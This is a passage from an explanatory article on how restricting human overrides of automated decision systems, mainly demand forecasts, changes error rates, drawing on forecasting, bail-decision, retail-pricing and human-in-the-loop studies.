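# How restricting human overrides changes the errors of automated decision systems

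## What an override is and which errors it can cause or prevent

An automated decision system is software that produces a forecast, score, recommendation or action, called the *default*, which takes effect unless someone changes it. Manufacturers use such systems to plan production, banks to assess loan applications, employers to screen job applicants and hospitals to check prescriptions. An *override* is any human change to the default, from a small adjustment to a full rejection.

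Organisations allow overrides because people sometimes have information that the software lacks. Many also limit overrides, because people often intervene when they should not, or overcorrect. Such a limit, or *restriction*, is a rule or system feature that blocks or discourages some overrides. It can prevent a bad override, but it can also prevent a good one or change the form that an override takes.

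Under the EU's AI Act, the person who oversees a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output (European Commission, *Article 14*). The act separately lists the power to halt the whole system with a "stop" button or something similar. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts stopping, overriding and modifying all as forms of intervention. An override as defined above changes a particular output and leaves the system running.

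### A planner and a sales forecast

Demand forecasting is a simple example. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues write that companies that make and distribute goods most commonly have a computer produce a first forecast of demand, which their planners then adjust.

Suppose a planner at a food manufacturer manages ketchup production. The software forecasts from past sales that 1,000 cases will be needed next month. If the planner does nothing, the factory makes 1,000 cases, so 1,000 is the default. If the planner changes the number to 1,200, that is an override. An override of a numerical output is called an *adjustment*, and it has a size (here, 200 cases) and a direction (up).

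The planner may have a good reason to override the forecast. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, contrast a planner who knows of a promotion next month that the statistical forecast leaves out with one who has only a gut feeling that the forecast is wrong. The gut feeling often has little basis. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) explains that statistical methods filter randomness out of past sales, whereas people tend to notice recent random movements. *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* (Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, 2016) adds that planners may want a sense of ownership over the forecast, or may want it to agree with a budget or target that senior managers have set. Either motive may lead a planner to change the forecast even when nothing is wrong with it.

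The planner decides whether to adjust and, if so, by how much. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) separate these two decisions in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*.

### Errors of intervening and of leaving alone

The first decision has four possible outcomes, because the default is either right or wrong and the planner either keeps it or overrides it. Keeping a right default is correct, and overriding it is an *unnecessary override*. Keeping a wrong default is a *missed override*. Overrides exist so that planners can change wrong defaults, although the change may still be a bad one.

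*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something has gone wrong. An unnecessary override is then a false alarm, and failing to make a necessary one is a miss. A planner who becomes more reluctant to intervene, without getting better at telling good forecasts from bad ones, will make fewer unnecessary overrides but miss more of the necessary ones.

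If the output is yes or no, such as whether to approve a loan, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one. A number can be wrong in more ways. The table shows what can happen to the ketchup forecast when the default is 1,000 cases.

| Actual demand | Planner's forecast | Outcome | Error of the default | Error of the final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 (no change) | Right default left alone | 0 | 0 |
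| 1,000 | 1,100 | Unnecessary override | 0 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 (no change) | Missed override | 200 | 200 |
| 1,200 | 900 | Wrong direction | 200 | 300 |
| 1,200 | 1,100 | Right direction, too small | 200 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | Exact correction | 200 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 1,300 | Oversized override that still helps | 200 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 1,500 | Oversized override that does harm | 200 | 300 |

An *oversized override* goes in the right direction but too far. It does harm only once it exceeds twice the correction that the default needed. Petropoulos and colleagues put this into a single ratio:

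β = (planner's forecast − default) / (actual demand − default)

β is the adjustment the planner made divided by the adjustment that would have been perfect. The size of the final error is |1 − β| times that of the default's error. An adjustment therefore reduces the error when β is between 0 and 2, leaves its size unchanged when β is 0 or 2, and increases it otherwise. A negative β means the planner adjusted the forecast in the wrong direction. If the default was exactly right, β is undefined because the denominator is zero, and any adjustment makes the forecast worse.

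Petropoulos and colleagues call an override a "big loss" when β is below −1 or above 3, which means that the planner has more than doubled the error. They distinguish such a loss from a large forecast error. If a promotion lifts demand to 2,000 cases and the planner raises the forecast from 1,000 to 1,400, the final forecast still misses by 600, but the override removed 400 cases of error. Because β is a relative measure, a big loss can also leave only a small error. If the default forecast is off by 2 cases, an adjustment of 7 in the right direction counts as a big loss, although the final forecast misses by just 5. Measuring how much harm overrides do therefore requires the error in cases as well as β.

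Software can also make these errors. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes software that makes its own adjustments to a base forecast, and its analysis of failures includes adjustments in the wrong direction and unnecessary adjustments. It also includes a type of error that a one-month example cannot show, in which the needed correction changes direction partway through the forecast period but the adjustment stays in one direction. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), an agent built on a large language model takes over revising the first forecast, within limits on what it may do.

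Judging a single override by its outcome is risky, since demand varies at random. A planner who raises the forecast on a hunch, in a month when sales happen to rise, has improved it by luck. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) repeats a proposal that organisations deal with this by recording when people change forecasts and comparing both versions with the actual figures. The comparison is easy for ketchup, because actual sales are known whichever forecast the factory used. It is harder for loans, because if a bank officer turns down an applicant whom the software had approved, nobody will find out whether that applicant would have repaid.

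### What an average error rate hides

The errors of many forecasts are usually summarized as an average. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors, ignoring their direction. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)* defines both.

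Suppose every monthly forecast misses by 10 cases in one year, while in the next year eleven forecasts are exact and one misses by 120. The MAE is 10 in both years, but the RMSE rises from 10 to about 35. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017) gives the identity behind this difference. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors, which for the second year is 1,200 = 100 + 1,100.

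Hodson (2022) argues in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* that neither measure is inherently better, since each suits a different distribution of errors. For the manufacturer, the cost of the errors also matters. If every missing or surplus case costs the same, the two years are equally bad. If the factory can absorb 10 cases without trouble but loses a supermarket contract over a shortage of 120, the second year is far worse. Outside forecasting, *AURA* (2026), on diagnosing failures in recommender systems, also treats frequency and harm separately, and keeps safety-relevant categories of failure in its results even when they affect few sessions.

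Neither measure shows whether errors go in the same direction, either. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, so an observer can predict where the next one will land. Noise is unpredictable scatter in the shots. In Kahneman's formula, total error is bias squared plus noise squared.

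Suppose the manufacturer sells 100 products and each forecast is off by 30 cases. If the errors are random, some too high and some too low, they largely cancel in the total, which will typically be off by about 300 cases. If one software fault makes every forecast 30 cases too high, the total is off by 3,000. The MAE and the RMSE are 30 in both situations. The second situation is a *systematic error*, meaning one fault repeated across many outputs.

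Planners who judge products separately tend to make scattered mistakes, unless they share a bias such as optimism about sales, while a fault in the software affects every product that depends on it. Removing human overrides may reduce the planners' mistakes but leave the software's faults uncorrected.

People disagree about how bad that would be. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines a related worry about hiring, where a single algorithm might replace the differing judgments of many recruiters. This resembles planting only one crop species, which increases the risk that the whole harvest fails. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, a shared algorithm leaves just as many people without a job as a mixture of algorithms would, though probably different people. They also think a shared algorithm may make discrimination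 easier to detect, because the outcomes depend on one ranking.

The first reply does not apply to the warehouse, because the total amount of forecast error isn't fixed and a fault that inflates every forecast produces surplus stock everywhere at once. The second reply applies better, provided that someone is checking.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures how often failures coincide by dividing the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected by chance. If three employers' programs each wrongly reject one applicant in ten, independently of one another, all three will wrongly reject about one in a thousand. If the observed rate were one in fifty, all three would be wrongly rejecting the same person about 20 times as often as chance predicts.

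### Forms of restriction

Organisations restrict overrides in several ways. The amounts in the last column are only illustrations.

| Restriction | What it forbids | In the planner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Size floor | Adjustments smaller than a set amount | With a floor of 50 cases, 1,000 may become 1,100 but not 1,020 |
| Size cap | Adjustments larger than a set amount | With a cap of 10%, the forecast must stay between 900 and 1,100 |
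| Required reason | Overrides without a stated reason | The planner must enter "promotion next month" before the new figure takes effect |
| Approval | Overrides on one person's authority | The sales manager must confirm the new figure |
| Override quota | Overrides beyond a set number in a period | The planner may change 20 of 200 forecasts each month |
| Hard stop | Passing a particular block alone | The software refuses any forecast above factory capacity until a supervisor lifts the block |
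| No override | Every override | The factory makes 1,000 cases |

A floor or cap on the size of an override makes sense only when the override changes a number. A floor is usually meant to influence whether planners adjust at all. The designer hopes that a planner who isn't allowed to make a small change will make none, and Goodwin and colleagues tested this in an experiment. A rule that requires a reason, by contrast, still lets planners choose any figure if they are willing to do the extra work of explaining it.

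The term "hard stop" is common in hospital software, where the roles can seem reversed because the doctor enters an order and the software flags it. The default is then to block the order, and a doctor who proceeds anyway overrides that default. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a *soft stop*, which usually requires the user only to acknowledge a warning, from a *hard stop*, which prevents the user from continuing. Some hard stops let the user continue after a substantial step, such as calling a pharmacist, which makes them close to an approval rule.

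Medical publications differ in how they use "soft stop" and "hard stop". In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a soft stop may require the user to give a reason, while *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies "hard stop" to any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on. The stricter sense, in which a user can dismiss a soft stop but cannot pass a hard stop alone, is more useful for comparing restrictions. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* adds a category called "restriction of choice", in which the hospital removes an option, such as a certain laboratory test, from the ordering system, so the doctor cannot select it and sees no warning.

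### Restriction and guidance

An organisation that dislikes its planners' overrides can restrict them, and it can also give the planners advice. The distinction goes back to Silver (1990), who studied decision support systems (software that helps people decide). Silver defined *system restrictiveness* as how much, and in what way, a system "limits its users' decision making processes to a subset of all possible procedures". *Decisional guidance* is how much, and in what way, it "guides its users in constructing and executing decision making processes", by helping them to choose and use its functions.

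Restrictiveness in this sense covers more than limits on overrides. It also includes leaving a complicated forecasting model out of the software, or confining a model setting to a safe range. *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness* (Silver, 1988) points out that anyone who relies on a particular system can use only some of the possible ways of deciding. Every system therefore restricts its users in some way, and designers choose how.

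Guidance is advice that the user may ignore. Goodwin and colleagues distinguish suggestive guidance, which recommends a course of action ("do not change this forecast"), from informative guidance, which supplies relevant facts, such as the effect of the last three promotions, and leaves the conclusion to the user. The software can offer either kind unasked or only on request. Silver (1991) notes in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support* that guidance can also be unintentional. A screen that shows last month's error in red may prompt planners to adjust, even if the designer only meant to make the screen easier to read.

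Restriction and guidance overlap. *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection* builds on Silver's concepts to explain how designers influence users by changing how much effort a strategy takes. *Induced system restrictiveness* (Chu and Elam, 1990) describes a subtle force that narrows decision-making by leading people to follow a particular process. A warning that takes one click to dismiss is close to pure guidance. A form with twenty compulsory fields still allows overrides, but when users are busy it may prevent as many as a ban would.

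### Rarer overrides, larger overrides and total harm

People often suspect that restricting overrides replaces many small, mostly harmless ones with a few large, damaging ones. This suspicion combines three claims, and whether one is true doesn't determine whether the next is.

Restricting overrides makes them rarer, and those that remain are larger on average. The average can rise because the small overrides have dropped out, even if the remaining ones are unchanged. It can also rise because people enlarge adjustments that they would otherwise have kept small. Only this enlargement adds new errors to the forecasts.

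The third claim, that total harm increases, does not follow from the other two. Suppose a planner makes ten unnecessary adjustments a month and each adds 10 cases of error, for a total of 100. A restriction reduces the adjustments to three a month, and each now adds 30 cases. The overrides have become rarer and larger, but the total error has fallen to 90 cases. If four adjustments had remained, it would have risen to 120. Large overrides may also be the useful ones, for example when a promotion requires 200 more cases.

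The same sum should include missed overrides. If the restriction also deters the planner from an adjustment that would have removed 200 cases of error, those 200 cases count against the restriction, even though the override log will have no entry for that month.

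## Which overrides help and which do harm

A restriction reduces total harm only if the overrides it prevents would have done more harm than good. Justifying a restriction therefore requires evidence that many overrides make things worse, and a way to tell in advance which ones will. Much of the evidence comes from demand forecasting, where actual sales show whether an override helped.

### Size and direction at four companies

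In a 2009 article on demand planning, Fildes and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies: a medicine manufacturer, a food manufacturer, a manufacturer of household cleaning products and a national retailer. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

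*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that the retailer's staff left about 50,000 of those 60,000 forecasts unchanged. The evidence on adjustments therefore comes from roughly 12,900 cases. For each company, the researchers separated upward from downward adjustments and split each group into a smaller and a larger half, measured as a percentage of the software's forecast. They then counted how often the planner had moved the forecast in the right direction.

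| Adjustments | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and Goodwin think larger adjustments do better because senior managers may notice a big change that goes wrong, so planners make one only when they have a good reason. Small adjustments include hedges based on unreliable information and tweaks meant to show that planners are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in forecast review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, and approve the later ones with little scrutiny once they are tired.

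The researchers attribute the poor record of upward adjustments to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. At the manufacturers, about a third of upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, a third were in the right direction but too large, and a third were too small. Almost half of the downward adjustments were in the right direction but too small, which still reduces the error.

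Given these results, an obvious restriction is to ban upward adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin measured accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which expresses each error as a percentage of actual sales before averaging. All adjustments together improved the manufacturers' MAPE by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that banning upward adjustments would have improved it by more than 20 points.

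That comparison overstates the benefit of a ban. Both numbers can be reproduced from the 2006 figures, but the 20 points is the average improvement among forecasts that planners lowered, while the 3.6 points is the average among all the forecasts they changed. Across all the changed forecasts, banning upward adjustments would have gained about 9 points, still more than twice what the planners achieved. However, a manufacturer that cannot raise its forecast before a promotion will run out of stock, and Fildes and Goodwin themselves call a complete ban unrealistic for most companies.

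Whether adjustments appear to help also depends on the error measure. If the forecast is 1,000 cases and sales are 500, the error is 100% of sales. If sales are 1,500, the same error of 500 cases is only 33%. The MAPE therefore penalises forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low, which counts against upward adjustments. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, argue that many of the usual error measures are unsuitable for judging adjustments to product-level demand forecasts. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments lowered the median percentage error from 20.2% to 17.6% but raised the average from 29.1% to 39.6%, mostly because of a minority of very bad adjustments.

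The retailer's results were much worse, with upward adjustments doubling the MAPE from 32% to 65%. But its staff were often choosing how much to stock rather than predicting the most likely demand. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. Many of these adjustments look like mistakes when judged as forecasts, but some may have been sensible decisions about stock.

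Fildes and colleagues also estimated the effect of setting a minimum size for adjustments by cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments in forecasts they had set aside for testing. For the manufacturers, the mean absolute percentage error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward adjustments and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. For the retailer, it barely changed for upward adjustments and rose for downward ones. The median error fell for upward adjustments, but Fildes and colleagues concluded that preventing small adjustments was unlikely to improve accuracy.

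This is less contradictory than it sounds, because small adjustments often go in the wrong direction but add little error when they do, and many small downward adjustments were cautious changes in the right direction. By contrast, cancelling a random half of the wrong-direction adjustments lowered the MAPE for every group, but a company can't identify those adjustments until the sales figures arrive. The calculation also assumes that planners who aren't allowed to make a small change will leave the forecast alone.

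### The pattern in later data

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) is the most thorough update, analysing about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones.

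The advantage of large adjustments therefore held for reductions, but the researchers report no matching benefit for large increases. *Effect Of Override Size On Forecast Value Add*, a research summary from MIT, reports that larger upward revisions reduced accuracy and explains that upward revisions often come from pressure to meet financial goals. If so, the argument that large adjustments take nerve fails for increases, because a planner needs courage to tell senior managers that sales will fall 30% short but not to give them the number they asked for.

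Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets also found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or not very informative cues. This weakens the main reason for allowing overrides. But it doesn't support setting a minimum size for overrides, because that would still allow the large upward adjustments.

### Differences between people

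A judge deciding on bail either follows an algorithm's recommendation or rejects it, so a rule can't limit the size of an override. As with rejected loan applicants, nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed statistical methods to account for these unknown outcomes and compared judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made choices no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

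The researchers found suggestive evidence that the better judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to striking events. So the usual reason for allowing human discretion, that people have information the software lacks, seems to be true of a minority of the judges.

If a court system had to choose one rule for all its judges, these results would favour removing the override, unless the best judges override far more often than the rest. A rule based on each judge's record could keep the good overrides, but such a record is much harder to compile for a judge than for a planner. The rule would need many decisions per judge, because a judge with only a few overrides can look skilled by luck, and a way to account for the missing outcomes.

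### Whether people catch the worst errors

One argument for still keeping a person in charge for emergencies is that people will notice when the software makes a serious mistake, even if they may do some harm by making needless changes to good outputs.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether human overrides help or do harm. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict the percentile ranks of American high school students in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles, each listing nine facts about a student, such as family background and favourite subject. Participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers selected the two sets of predictions to be almost identical. One group had to accept the predictions, while the other could change them freely. Participants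 earned more for accurate answers but got no feedback during the task.

The people who could change predictions did so 63% of the time, and this made the results slightly worse. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that could change nothing. Sele and Chugunova also looked separately at the worst quarter of the predictions, which missed by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed these less often than the others (60% versus 64%) and, when they did, by a smaller amount (9.6 percentiles on average versus 11.3).

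One reason may be that participants had nothing to indicate which predictions were bad. They had the same facts as the model, so a misleading student profile would distort both their estimates and the model's. A planner who knows about a promotion, by contrast, may have information the model lacks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can't be expected to catch large errors just by looking at an output, but weaker evidence about people who have an independent source of information.

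A wrong output can also affect the judgment of the person checking it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgments. A person in this position is therefore a poor safeguard against the system's errors.

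Sele and Chugunova found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could override it. Participants chose the algorithm over the human in 66% of cases when they had to accept the prediction, and the share was 7 percentage points higher when they could change it. If people would otherwise refuse to use a good system, a small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting.

### Experiments that switched overrides off

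Comparing a planner's forecast with the software's is a poor way to measure how overrides affect profit, because a better forecast for a product that hardly sells earns almost nothing. Several companies have measured the effect on profit directly by letting staff override the software for some products and not for others.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides of a decision tool at a car parts retailer reduced profit by 5.77%. The overrides raised profit on products whose sales were still growing, but these gains were smaller than the losses on mature or declining products.

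In a later experiment, again with a chain that sells spare parts, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found the opposite (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025). They assigned 17,476 products to one of two conditions. In one, an algorithm managed the stock using its own demand forecast. In the other, merchants could change that forecast before the algorithm used it. Allowing changes raised profit by 4.92% on average.

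Merchants in the first experiment overrode the tool's decisions, while those in the second changed an input and left the final calculation to the software. That difference might explain the results, but neither experiment compared the two arrangements. Both experiments found that human changes helped with growing products, for which past sales are a poor guide. In the second, the mean squared forecast error for these products was 5.98 without overrides and 2.35 with them. For established products, it was about 2.25 either way.

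Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the gross margin each had earned in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for about two thirds of the total extra profit, while overrides reduced profit in some of the lower groups. These results fit the researchers' expectation that merchants would do better where they had more reason to try. A company could use a product's margin and age to decide whether to allow overrides, since it knows both before anyone changes the forecast.

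The online fashion retailer Zalando tried a more direct filter. Its algorithm sets discounts, and category managers can override them, but only to lower a price further and by the same discount in every country. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, ranked the managers' proposed changes by comparing their predicted profit margin with that of the algorithm's price. For 15 days, in 12 countries, they blocked a randomly chosen part of the worse-ranked half without the managers' knowledge. Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30% and cut sales of the affected products by 65%, but profit on them rose by 237%.

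In a second experiment, covering eight countries and 13 days, the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue from the products that managers had tried to change fell by 38%, and the overall effect on profit was not statistically significant. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to increase it, although this time the increase was too uncertain to count as a finding.

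Zalando's filter uses the company's own algorithmic predictions to evaluate a manager's price. If those predictions contain a systematic error, such as missing a sudden change in fashion, an override that corrects the error may look unprofitable and be blocked. This risk is lowest when the algorithm is working well, which is also when overrides are least necessary. An average over two weeks would not reveal the problem.

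### When size separates good adjustments from bad ones

A simple model can show when the size of an adjustment is a useful sign of its quality. Let *e* be the correction that the default needs, so that *e* = 200 if the software forecasts 1,000 cases and demand turns out to be 1,200. The planner doesn't see *e* directly, but perceives *s* = *e* + *n*, where the noise *n* is the error in the planner's impression, and adjusts the forecast by *s*.

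Suppose the software's output needs a correction of *e* and the planner supplies *e* + *n*, where *n* is the planner's error. The squared error is *e*² without the override and *n*² with it, so the override reduces the squared error by *e*² − *n*². It helps when the software's error is larger in magnitude than the planner's.

Nobody can observe *e* and *n* separately at the time, but a manager can see *s*, the size of the adjustment. Suppose that *e* and *n* are independent and normally distributed around zero, and define

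r = var(e) / (var(e) + var(n))

This is the share of the variation in the planner's adjustments that reflects real errors in the default. Given an adjustment of *s*, the best estimate of *e* is *rs* and the best estimate of *n* is (1 − *r*)*s*. The remaining uncertainty is the same for both, so it cancels when one subtracts the expected value of *n*² from that of *e*²:

expected gain = r²s² − (1 − r)²s² = (2r − 1)s²

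Because *s*² is never negative, the sign depends only on *r*. If *r* is above one half, adjustments of every size help on average. If it is below, adjustments of every size do harm, and the largest do the most. Banning only the small ones doesn't make sense in either case.

The formula also implies that adjustments can usually go in the right direction and still increase error. Suppose a planner's noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the default's errors have a standard deviation of 5, so *r* is 0.2. Adjustments of 5 units go in the right direction about 59% of the time and adjustments of 20 units about 81% of the time, but the expected increase in squared error grows from 15 to 240 because the larger adjustments go much too far. Without the accuracy results, the rising percentages in the table for the four companies would therefore not be enough to show that large adjustments help.

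Kesavan and colleagues derived an equivalent condition for their merchants and measured its parts. Leaving average bias aside, an override reduces error only if its covariance with the needed correction is more than half its own variance. The merchants' changes had a variance of about 2,361 and a covariance with the needed correction of about 2,065. The ratio of covariance to variance, which corresponds to *r* in the model, is 0.87, well above one half, so the changes contained some noise but much more information.

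The size of an override becomes informative when a planner deals with two kinds of case. In an invented example, 90% of cases are routine, and the correction they need has a standard deviation of 5. The other 10% involve an upcoming event, such as a promotion, and the correction they need has a standard deviation of 40. The planner's noise has a standard deviation of 10 in both kinds. On average, overrides do harm in routine cases, where *r* is 0.2, and help in event cases, where it is about 0.94.

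A manager who sees only the adjustment can't be sure whether it came from an event or a routine case, but most large adjustments come from events and most small ones from routine cases.

| Size of adjustment | Probability of an event | Expected gain in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | −54 |
| 20 | 12% | −171 |
| 29 | 40% | about 0 |
| 40 | 92% | 1,219 |

Adjustments smaller than about 29 units do harm on average, and larger ones help. This matches a 2009 finding by Fildes and colleagues that small adjustments often did harm and large ones helped. No single value of *r* could produce this change from harm to benefit.

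Even so, letting the planner adjust freely is better here than allowing no overrides. Without overrides, the mean squared error is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 1,600 = 182.5. With free overrides, it is 100, because only the planner's noise remains. Free overrides raise the mean squared error in routine cases from 25 to 100, which adds 67.5 to the overall figure, but they lower it in event cases from 1,600 to 100, which subtracts 150. A floor near 29 units could do better than either policy, provided that planners respond to it by leaving small errors alone.

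The example assumes that the planner can recognise events. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could not pick out the predictions that most needed correcting. If the planner in the model could not tell when an event was coming and made purely random adjustments, those adjustments would add their variance of 100 to the default's mean squared error, raising it to 282.5. Large adjustments would do the most harm.

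Optimism also changes the result. If the planner's impression is too high by an average of *b* units, the expected gain for a single kind of case becomes (2*r* − 1)*s*² − 2*rbs*. The last term makes upward adjustments worse and downward ones better, as in the company data. If *r* is 0.8 and *b* is 10, an upward adjustment must exceed about 27 units to help on average, while a downward one helps at any size. A floor might then make sense for increases alone, even if there are no rare events.

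A minimum size for adjustments works only if planners are equally optimistic in small and large ones. Fildes and colleagues found that bias tended to grow with the size of the adjustment in the four companies they studied. When a planner's largest increases are also the most exaggerated, a minimum size lets through the adjustments that most need checking.

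## An experiment that banned small adjustments

Goodwin and colleagues tested how people respond to a ban on small adjustments to forecasts in an experiment with 130 business students in Sydney, published in 2011. The ban made adjustments rarer and larger, and it made the forecasts less accurate on the researchers' main measure.

### The forecasting task

Each student played a forecaster at a manufacturer that supplies supermarkets. The screen showed 30 months of past sales for one product and a statistical forecast for the next month. The student could keep or change the forecast, and then the program moved on to the following month. Each student made 41 forecasts.

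A message board sometimes gave information that the statistical forecast left out. In nine of the 41 months, a supermarket ran a promotion, and the board announced it along with the estimated effects of similar past promotions. In seven other months, the board carried rumours and hunches, such as a sales manager's gut feeling that sales would be slightly better than expected. Some of these comments contradicted each other. When they pointed in one direction, it was the right one 62.5% of the time. The remaining 25 months had neither promotions nor rumours.

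The researchers generated the sales figures, so they knew how much of each month's sales was underlying demand and how much was random noise. They created four sales histories, two with little noise and two with a lot, and each student worked with one.

A control group of 44 students could change any forecast by any amount. Another 44 could only make changes of at least a minimum size, which the researchers tried to set high enough to exclude reactions to noise but low enough to allow adjustments for promotions. The minimum was 31 units for products with little noise and 51 for those with a lot. It suited the less noisy products better, because only about 5% of their normal months would have needed a correction that large, compared with about 32% for the noisier products.

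Students who tried a smaller change saw the message "The system will not allow adjustments of [x] units or less," followed by an explanation that the system permitted changes only for major factors missing from the statistical forecast. The students could then enter a larger change or accept the original forecast.

The other 42 students received guidance. If they tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, they saw a prompt asking whether they were sure and a warning that a change would probably reduce accuracy. If they left a promotion forecast alone, they saw advice to consider adjusting it. To reject the advice, they had to click a button confirming their decision. The control group's results supported the advice, as more than 70% of adjustments outside promotion months failed to improve the forecast, while 83% of those in promotion months improved it.

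### Fewer adjustments and larger errors

The table compares the three groups with the unadjusted statistical forecasts. Adjustment sizes are percentages of the statistical forecast. The errors are average percentage errors measured against underlying demand, because the researchers did not expect anyone to predict the noise.

| | Control | Size floor | Guidance | Unchanged forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
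| Forecasts adjusted, normal months | 21% | 15% | 16% | |
| Forecasts adjusted, rumour months | 51% | 39% | 39% | |
| Forecasts adjusted, promotion months | 76% | 61% | 88% | |
| Average size of adjustment | 23.2% | 31.2% | 16.9% | |
| Error, normal months | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| Error, rumour months | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| Error, promotion months | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 30.2% |
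| Error, all months | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% | 22.4% |

In normal months, when students had no good reason to intervene, the floor reduced the number of adjustments by about a third. The error still went up because the remaining adjustments did more damage on average. The control group's adjustments raised the error in normal months by 3.3 percentage points compared with leaving the forecasts alone. Students in that group changed 21% of the forecasts, so each adjustment added about 16 points on average. The same calculation for the floor group gives about 35 points.

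In promotion months, when human judgment was most useful, the control group's adjustments reduced the error from 30.2% to 22.7%. The floor group's adjustments reduced it only to 28.9%, so the floor removed most of the benefit.

None of the groups did better overall than the unchanged statistical forecasts, although a different rule might have helped. If the control group had adjusted forecasts only in promotion months, its average error would have been about 20.8%. A company could enforce such a rule because it knows in advance when a promotion is due. However, the estimate assumes that planners would make the same promotion adjustments under the rule as they did without it, which the experiment gives reason to doubt.

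### What students did after a refusal

The program recorded whether students enlarged or dropped an adjustment after it refused the change, so both responses can be counted. Goodwin and colleagues report the results as percentages, from which readers can calculate the number of forecasts.

| Months | Adjustments attempted | Refused as too small | Then enlarged | Then abandoned | Enlarged without improving accuracy |
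|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 211 | 79 | 28 (35%) | 51 | 26 (92.9%) |
| Rumour | 133 | 42 | 28 (67%) | 14 | 22 (78.6%) |
| Promotion | 257 | 48 | 34 (71%) | 14 | 9 (26.5%) |

In normal months, students usually gave up after a refusal, as the designers had hoped. When they had seen a reason to adjust on the message board, they usually entered a larger adjustment instead. They did this almost as often for a rumour as for a promotion, although promotions were much better evidence. The floor therefore stopped many adjustments that students had little reason to make, but it was much less effective at stopping those based on rumours.

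The floor also discouraged students from trying to adjust forecasts. In promotion months, students with the floor tried to adjust 64.9% of forecasts, compared with 76.0% in the control group. This difference of 44 attempts accounts for most of the additional missed overrides. Only 14 promotion adjustments were lost because a student gave up after a refusal.

Across all months, the control group made 691 adjustments, of which 348 improved the forecast. The floor group made 522, of which 220 did. The floor group made 41 fewer adjustments that failed to help, but also 128 fewer that helped. The floor filtered adjustments worse than chance, since about half of the control group's adjustments improved accuracy and only 42% of the floor group's did.

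Goodwin and colleagues had also expected the floor to save time once students learned that small changes were pointless. Refusals became less frequent during the experiment, but students with the floor did not forecast significantly faster than the control group. There was also little sign that they learned from the floor when to adjust. They made fewer unnecessary adjustments in later normal months, but so did the control group.

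### Weaknesses in the evidence

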